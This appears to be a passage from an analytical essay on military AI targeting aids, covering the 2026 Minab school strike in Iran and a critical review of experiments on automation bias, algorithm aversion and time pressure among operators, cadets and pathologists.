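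The public evidence is not enough to establish how long reviews usually took. The officers described their own experience and may not have been typical, while the military has an interest in denying that its checks were cursory. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review that covers Lavender, cautions that the precise role of such software in a particular use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access.

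### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

Official statements about AI in the Iran war are general. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI tools. In a statement quoted by CNA, he said these tools can turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. He was describing how they sift data so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react, and he did not say how long the decisions themselves take.

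Press reports are more specific but depend on unnamed officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The work includes judging how each target serves the aims of the operation. Analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally also helped assess targets. Maven is now used between the initial intelligence and the later stages of review, which the reported time saving does not cover.

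US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the air campaign. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and cites an anonymous official who claimed that language models add a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. The Cipher Brief puts the total for the 38-day campaign at roughly 13,000 targets. These figures average about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every 4 minutes over the whole campaign.

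Neither figure shows how long each review took, because reviewers can work in parallel and planners were already choosing targets before the war began. If 100 reviewers had worked ten hours a day for five days on the first 1,000 targets, each target would have received 5 hours of a reviewer's time. If 10 reviewers had covered the same targets in a single ten-hour day, each target would have received 6 minutes. The number of strikes is consistent with both cases. To tell which is closer to the truth, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and for how long.

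Even the US military may lack some of the records needed to compare reviews of targets that software proposed with reviews of targets that people found. CNA describes a US airstrike in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but the military has since said that it cannot tell whether a particular strike involved AI.

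### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children.

US officials have accepted responsibility only in private. Within a week, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that a general from outside Centcom was put in charge of a formal investigation. The US broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by WBOI, confirmed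 that a preliminary internal inquiry found the United States responsible.

The fullest account of the causes comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. They also blamed outdated intelligence, cuts in the staff who assess the risk to civilians, and too much reliance on AI. Some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

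None of this shows that AI selected the school or mistook it for a military building. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

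A longer review might have caught the mistake, since anyone who examined a recent image closely could have seen the playground. But the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years before the rush to plan the war's opening day, so time pressure can explain why the last checks failed but not why the error was still there. The school was a fixed building, so the argument for striking mobile launchers quickly did not apply to it. The urgency came from the plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

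Another possible cause is the lack of a review of the risk to civilians. According to the Los Angeles Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon teams that did these reviews, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and no member of any such team reviewed the site. The cuts had left fewer reviewers for more targets. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

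In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check whether the school was a military target, a failure that it wrote "went beyond negligence". As the Los Angeles Times reports it, the finding does not assign a share of the blame to software.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related intelligence review. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers planned in October to hold back the main report until after the US midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The same article lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, but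 its source is a Bloomberg investigation that appears to be the same reporting as the Los Angeles Times account, so it is not independent confirmation. Draft legislation in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. If the report records when each reviewer received and approved the Minab file, the committee could see how long they spent on it.

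## Why operators follow wrong advice and reject correct advice

A longer review of the Minab file could have helped only if the reviewer had used the time to question the entry in it. In experiments, people often follow a computer's wrong advice even when the correct information is on the same screen, and they also reject correct advice.

### When to follow the software

Neither choice is a mistake in itself. Suppose an operator has to call each aircraft friendly or hostile, and that she and the software make their errors independently. She is right with probability p and the software with probability r. When they disagree, the average chance that the software is right is:

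r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

If an operator is right 77% of the time and the software 90%, the software is right in 73% of their disagreements. If the software is right only 60% of the time, that share falls to 31%. It exceeds half exactly when the software is more accurate than the operator. An operator who can only guess should therefore follow even mediocre software, while a skilled one should overrule it.

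This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and that the operator has no time to check. An experiment is good evidence of automation bias only if the participants followed the advice despite having better evidence available.

### Shortcuts, attention and responsibility

One explanation is that automation bias is a mental shortcut. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called it a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a targeting officer accepts the AI's label for a lorry because such labels have usually been right, and this saves her the effort of examining the image. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka points out that this could happen in two ways. The officer might never look at the image, or she might look but give it too little weight. Making the image more prominent would help only in the first case.

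Another explanation is that operators with several jobs look less often at the one the software is handling, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review. This makes sense while the software works, but the operator may not be looking when it misses something.

People also tend to make less effort when they share a job. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. An operator may treat the software as another member of the group and leave some of the watching to it.

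### The simulated flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the best-known test of these ideas, and Skitka's NASA report describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

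Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always correct.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

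Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as an alarm about modern cockpits. But over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better:

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Aid missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
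| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

(Subtracting the other rows from the total gives the 6.0 for students without the aid.)

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed. The aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on those twelve events did more than 1.8 times the damage of any other mistake. Such a difference is easy to imagine in air defence or baggage screening.

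On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They put it at about 82% both for announcing events and for giving instructions, when it was 94% for each. They still followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfectly reliable. This suggests that many of them did not look at the instruments, although the experiment did not record where they were looking.

The attention account has less support. If the aid had freed attention for other tasks, the students who had it should have followed the moving target better than those without it, but Skitka found no significant difference. Both groups also rated the work equally difficult and reported equal effort. These results are discouraging for employers who buy such an aid to relieve their staff.

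Errors correlated more strongly with responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person would reduce errors. She found no significant difference in commission or omission errors. However, the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the pairs did not have two people free to watch. Students whose instructors explained automation bias made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors.

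Mosier, Skitka and Heers held airline-type pilots accountable for how they used the automation in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots feel more accountable.

### Why a reliable aid hides its rare errors

Suppose each check takes 30 seconds. If the software is right 94% of the time, an operator who checks everything will find an error after about 8 minutes, on average. If it is right 99.9% of the time, she will need more than 8 hours, or a full shift, so she gets almost no reward for checking and little practice at recognising a mistake.

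A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Perhaps people keep checking an aid that is sometimes poor.

A more reliable aid can be safer even when its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations. If 200 are wrong and the operator catches 70% of those, 60 errors get through. If only 10 are wrong and she catches 20%, 8 get through. However, an organisation that relies on her to catch most of those 10 errors will overestimate its safety.

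The kind of help the software gives also matters. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a simulated command and control task. Each had to find the most dangerous enemy target and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software only organised the information, while three others also helped with the choice, to different degrees. The software was right on either 60% or 80% of trials.

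When the software was right, people decided faster than without it. At 80% reliability, its errors reduced their accuracy more when it helped with the choice than when it only organised information. At 60%, errors in both kinds of support hurt performance. A plausible reason for the difference at 80% is that people given organised information still have to compare the options, and may notice an error, whereas people given a ready-made choice can skip the comparison. The experiment had only 18 participants, so it can't show how large the difference would be among trained staff.

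### Why people reject correct advice

Algorithm aversion has several possible causes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which a failure made people distrust a system that was normally very reliable. It also cites evidence that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and that confident people can unfairly reject a machine's input.

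False alarms probably add to the distrust. An operator may also have information that the software lacks, such as a phone call from the pilot's base. She may then be right to reject its advice, even if the software is usually more accurate than she is. An observer can't distinguish this from aversion without finding out what she knew.

### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

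Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had reported a military signal, which probably came from another aircraft at the airfield. Fogarty thought others had then unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. He concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have played a major role. He also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system.

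Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In Fogarty's account, however, Aegis held the correct altitude and transponder code but left the crew to identify the aircraft, so there was no system identification for them to reject. The case shows that people can still make errors when a system's data is correct, because they may misread the data or not consult it.

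The role of stress is also disputed. Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School offers a more mundane explanation for the reported descent. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and a calm person could make the same mistake.

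People can also remember evidence that was not there when they are not in battle. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots in simulated flights were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not appeared. Nobody measured the Vincennes crew's stress, so Fogarty could only infer it from the gap between the recordings and the crew's accounts.

### The Patriots: wrong data, little chance to check

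In the Patriot accidents of 2003, crews acted on incorrect output from the software. The accidents killed both airmen aboard a Tornado and the pilot of an F/A-18.

In a 2004 summary of its Tornado investigation, the British Ministry of Defence reported that the Patriot software had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery did not yet have all its communications equipment, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course.

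The crew followed wrong advice, but it's less clear that they showed automation bias, because they believed a missile was heading for them and had few ways to check. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's procedures direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which a software error combined with an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

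The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, added in 2005 that the war had involved about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, false alarms would outnumber real missiles four to one. A crew could not have learned this from exercises that contained mostly real threats.

The two cases would need different remedies. A rule to trust the system might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crew already had such a rule. Time was very short in both cases, but neither investigation can show what the same people would have done with more of it.

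### The nine-country experiment

Few experiments have studied reliance on AI in military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden.

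In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. With AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The model's predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

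The curve measures how readily people switch, which differs from bias because switching to correct advice is a good decision. The evidence is more direct for participants who had done poorly in practice, whose accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly, so the curve is uncertain for people with the most AI background.

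Less skilled participants were also more likely to change their answers to follow AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 percentage points, but they combined shorter deadlines with hidden features, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure alone.

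### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The main analysis covered AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
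|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's predicted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but the difference in rejecting correct advice was negligible. The model's rates for following wrong advice are about twice the raw rates because the model uses only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong and the necessary data were complete. The raw rates, 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public, are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. If half the trials had wrong advice, the cadets' 20 errors would be 7.8% of those trials and the public's 143 would be 18.0%, very close to the model's figures. The model also adjusts for age, sex, AI background, attitudes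 to AI and practice scores.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe, because by the same reasoning both groups would have rejected it about nine times out of ten. The table probably includes cadets whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to change it, although Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. If 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of them, that makes 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the table.

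If so, the 44.4% counts both agreement and rejection, so it cannot show how common algorithm aversion was, or that it was more common than automation bias. The rates of following wrong advice would also understate susceptibility, because some participants had already chosen the same wrong answer and could not switch to it.

### Does training explain the cadets' advantage?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had a stronger AI background, scoring 0.41 against the public's 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also more sceptical, disagreeing on balance that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public agreed.

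They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young members of the public hardly responded to the description. The description did not help anyone tell good advice from bad, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random. Outside such an experiment, a tested system should deserve more trust.

The model provides little evidence that AI education was the cause. If it were, people with more AI background should have made fewer errors than others in their group, but background had no significant effect in the model. Military training in general could still have had an effect, since the AI questions did not measure it. The model also tested only for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study.

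The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public and 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the computer's, so much of what the study counts as automation bias among the public may have been a sensible choice. A gap remains when the model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

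Another problem is that the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given millions of people direct experience of AI errors. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI probably had not changed much either. The first point is true, but it does not address whether people had become warier of AI advice. University students tested in 2025 might have responded more like the cadets.

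West Point also selects its students before it trains them. All the cadets attended one American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. Of the cadets invited, 55% did not complete the survey. The participants risked nothing by being wrong, and cadets are not yet officers with combat experience.

Finally, the experiment could not detect omission errors, because the software never missed anything that the participant could have reported. Skitka's students missed about 40% of the events that their aid failed to announce, and teaching them about automation bias did not reduce these errors. Nobody knows whether the cadets would have done better. To find out whether West Point's training explains the cadets' results, researchers could test new and graduating cadets in the same year, alongside civilian students of similar ability. They could also measure omission errors by including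 some rounds in which the software misses an enemy aircraft.

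## What experiments with deadlines have found

The West Point cadets received all their advice under time pressure, so their results cannot show what effect the pressure had. To measure that effect, researchers give people the same task with more time and with less. They generally expect people with a deadline to decide on less evidence, and therefore to check less and accept more advice. Several experiments support this, but others found no such effect, and in some the deadline improved people's decisions.

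### What a deadline should do

Psychologists often explain hurried decisions with evidence accumulation models, in which a person collects noisy evidence until one answer is far enough ahead of the other. Suppose a baggage screener is looking at a blurred shape in an X-ray image. Each glance suggests that the shape is a knife or that it isn't, and 60% of her glances are right. She decides when one answer leads by six glances, which takes about 25 glances on average, and she is right 92% of the time. When the queue grows, she settles for a lead of three, which takes about 8 glances on average, but she is right only 77% of the time.

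In such a model, the software's advice can act as a head start for one of the answers. Suppose she gives it the same weight as two glances. Then:

chance of a correct decision = (1 − x^(k + h)) ÷ (1 − x^(2k))

Here k is the lead she requires, and x is the share of misleading glances divided by the share of accurate ones, in this case 0.4 ÷ 0.6. The head start h is 2 if the advice is right, −2 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none. The advice supplies a third of the lead when she requires six, but two-thirds when she requires only three.

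The table gives the results for software that is right 95% of the time. With the murky image, only 52% of her glances indicate the correct answer.

| | Blurred image, unhurried | Blurred image, hurried | Murky image, unhurried | Murky image, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with advice | 93% | 94% | 76% | 86% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 19% | 63% | 56% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 96% | 92% | 75% | 83% |

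Agreement is the share of all her decisions that match the software's. Acceptance of wrong advice is the share of the software's errors that she goes along with, so it is the closest of the three to a rate of commission errors. Studies often call these outcomes "reliance", although they can change separately. With the blurred image, hurrying more than triples her acceptance of wrong advice but raises her agreement by only one point, because nearly all of the advice is right and she would have matched most of it anyway. A researcher who recorded only agreement would therefore find almost no effect from the deadline.

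With the murky image, her glances are little better than guesses. If she takes her time, a long run of them can outweigh advice that is far more reliable than they are. A deadline makes this less likely, so she accepts more wrong advice but also much more correct advice, and her accuracy rises.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, predict that people under time pressure will accept wrong advice more often, for a similar reason. They base this on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Moving away from that information takes effort, and people in a hurry may stop sooner.

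Both explanations depend on the advice arriving before the operator has made up her mind. If it comes later, she already has an answer and may not have time to reconsider it. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the advice. People usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider, but shortening the time before their first answer had no consistent effect.

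### When hurry improves the result

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of diagnostic software. They varied the time available and the software's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the software more, which improved overall performance when the software was highly reliable and harmed it when the software was not.

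In a related paper from the same year, summarised in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore the advice of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the advice and did as well as the aid or better. The deadline therefore reduced the algorithm aversion seen in the unhurried group.

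The 2013 experiment also varied how hard the targets were to find. The deadline helped less when the targets were easy to find, as one would expect from the model, because a person who can see the target clearly loses more by cutting the search short.

People who get used to complying with a decision aid under time pressure can keep complying after the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University did two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had to hurry in the first session did equally well in the second whether or not they had to hurry again. They had found that complying worked, and kept doing it when they had time to overrule the aid.

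Rice and colleagues suggest that deliberate time pressure could make people use reliable software more. This would be risky in practice, because an organisation would have to know that the software was still reliable under current conditions. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had learned to comply with their software. An operator who has learned to comply in training might also take longer to notice that the software had got worse.

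In strike planning, unlike target detection, the operator can choose whether to ask the software for help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead. Participants also had to favour important missions, missiles with a good chance of hitting, and ships due back in port soon. They could match missiles by hand or call up a computer-generated plan, which always met the equipment requirements but was usually not the best plan possible.

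In the easier scenario, participants had five minutes to plan. The harder one also started with five minutes, but after three and a half minutes participants were told to reverse the priorities of the missions, which left 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of calling the software were twice as high in the harder scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.4 times. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios, and neither did the sequences of mouse actions that Boussemart and colleagues used to identify people's strategies.

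The shorter time alone probably did not cause the extra calls, because the new order also gave people a second plan to make. Someone who always began with the computer's plan would have called it twice in the harder scenario and once in the easier one, however much time was left. The experiment also provides no evidence about automation bias, because the software's plans were never wrong in the sense of breaking a rule.

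In interviews afterwards, several participants said they should have used the software after the new order but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they thought they could do better by hand, and they appeared to have the most trouble when the priorities changed. The best performer in the harder scenario trusted the software, used it after the new order, and then improved its plan by reassigning a pair of missiles. Time pressure can therefore make people use software less if they don't already know how it fits into the job. Boussemart and colleagues suspect that their participants had too little training, since people performed better in whichever scenario they did second.

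### Advice before or after a first judgment

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants in a baggage screening task either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some participants had no aid, some had a highly reliable aid and some had an aid of low reliability. In one experiment the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter time harmed performance whether or not they had an aid. In the other experiment the advice came after the inspection but before the final decision, and the shorter time harmed the performance only of people who had no aid.

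A plausible explanation is that a screener who has just rushed an inspection knows how little she saw and can use the advice to make up for what she missed. Advice that comes first may instead affect how carefully she looks. But the two versions were separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

Neither of Rieger and Manzey's experiments found any benefit from hurrying. In both, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they were overruling it when they should not have, and the deadline apparently did not stop them. This conflicts with the drone studies, in which hurried people used a reliable aid better than unhurried people did.

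Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in one experiment and also counted how often people followed bad advice. Their 316 online participants played doctors prescribing a medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so the task needed logic but no medical knowledge. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. It gave a short explanation that people could check against the rules.

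Half of the participants saw no clock. The others saw one timer for the 20-minute session and another that suggested a limit of 60 seconds for each alien. They could take longer, but the second timer then turned red and counted the extra time. When the AI's advice came after a first answer, the suggested limit for reconsidering was 20 seconds.

| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timers | Accuracy, without → with timers | Followed wrong or second-best advice, without → with timers |
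|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | |
| Before any answer | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

The timers significantly increased how often people followed bad advice when they saw it before answering. The rise was smaller, and only marginal, among those who answered before seeing the advice. The first result agrees with Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, in which participants caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

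But accuracy with the AI fell by only about 3 points, compared with 15 points for people who had no help. Judged by accuracy alone, the software seemed to protect people from the effects of the deadline, but by the other measure it led them into more errors of a particular kind. Both can be true because the advice was more often good than bad, and people in a hurry can gain as much from the good advice as they lose from the bad.

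The rise from 41% to 59% probably overstates how much the timers increased automation bias. A person may reach the same wrong answer as the AI without its influence, and the unaided group made more errors when hurried, so some of the extra matches could be coincidence. Half of the bad advice was for a medicine that would have worked, so a doctor who is short of time might reasonably accept it.

Participants who saw the advice first completed puzzles nearly twice as fast with the timers as without them. At the average speeds, they would have treated about 29 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 16. Even at slightly lower accuracy, they would have made many more correct prescriptions, but they would also have lost about twice as many points to errors, roughly 8 instead of 4. Whether the extra correct prescriptions justify the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does.

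People who often followed bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten as well. Swaroop and colleagues therefore divided another group, who had received a random mixture of the kinds of help, into a half that followed bad advice more and a half that followed it less. On hard puzzles with the timers running, the half that followed it more were 55% accurate when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half were about equally accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. This suggests that asking for a first answer is worth the time for some operators but not for others. However, the comparison was exploratory, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test a system that adapts to each person. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would follow bad advice more, so an employer would have to observe people at work to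 find out.

### Responsibility and wrong advice in a Belgian drone task

Students and online volunteers may care less about a wrong answer than soldiers do about a wrong strike. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone operators. In each scenario they decided whether to attack a group of enemies, given the possible risks to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure. They had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks of scenarios and 4 seconds in the others. If they did not answer in time, the next scenario began. In some scenarios, an AI recommended a decision after they had read the details.

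The participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was plainly justified and in 2% of those where it plainly was not. They attacked in 60% of the morally difficult scenarios, in which an attack could kill civilians but holding back could lead to allied deaths.

After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 with the AI. It was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4. In the morally difficult scenarios, the shorter deadline reduced the average from 73.8 to 70.3. All of these differences were statistically significant but small for a 200-point scale, and people still felt largely responsible.

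A person with only 4 seconds to decide has less control over the decision, so a slightly lower rating may be accurate rather than an evasion of duty. Participants had also just seen whether the outcome was good or bad, which could have affected their ratings.

In their discussion, Salatino and colleagues treat the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that a short deadline adds to people's mental load and can make them rely too much on automation. But they report no measure of load or reliance. They report how often people attacked and how responsible they felt, but not how often people followed the AI or whether its advice was right. A person can feel less responsible and still reject the advice. Skitka's students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility did make more errors, but this was a correlation, and the study did not vary their deadlines.

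The analyses also appear to have left out some of the 36 participants. The degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, imply about 34 participants for the ratings and about 28 for the decisions to attack. The paper does not explain these lower numbers.

A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, examines reliance on AI directly. Military cadets and officers again acted as drone operators under high and low time pressure, with and without an AI, but some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. People were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it. The shorter deadline did not increase this effect, and time pressure alone did not significantly change their moral decisions. As in the 2025 paper, people felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure. They seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave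 wrong advice.

The preprint therefore contradicts what Salatino and colleagues inferred from the ratings. However, the two papers may not be independent. Both describe cadets and officers in the same role, and *Split-Second Decisions* uses 15 scenarios that clearly call for an attack, 15 that clearly do not and 15 that are morally difficult, which matches the structure of the 2025 experiment. The papers could report different analyses of the same experiment, or two experiments with some of the same people, so they can't safely be counted as two separate confirmations that AI lowers people's sense of responsibility.

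Expert officers who assessed the preprint's difficult scenarios chose to attack 20% of the time, while participants in the 2025 paper attacked three times as often. This is another odd result if the scenarios were the same. The experts did not have to decide in seconds, but the participants were also younger on average than experienced officers would be and were playing a game, so it would be wrong to attribute the gap to the deadline.

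### How often, and how badly, pathologists erred

The best data on how a deadline affects specialists in their own field come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. Each looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with help from an AI. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was real, and its estimates were highly accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for many of the others.

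Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it put the sample on the correct side of that threshold. They defined automation bias as switching from a correct estimate made alone to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

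The mistakes did appear to be worse under time pressure. The estimates were wrong by an average of 19 percentage points in the 19 reversals without a countdown, and by 28 points in the 19 with one. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as an increase in the severity of automation bias, but they did not test it statistically because there were so few cases. The errors in each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. A rough calculation from these figures gives the difference a 95% margin of about 13 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with no effect.

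The evidence is better that people moved closer to the AI when they were in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as:

reliance = shift from first estimate ÷ (shift from first estimate + remaining distance to the AI's estimate)

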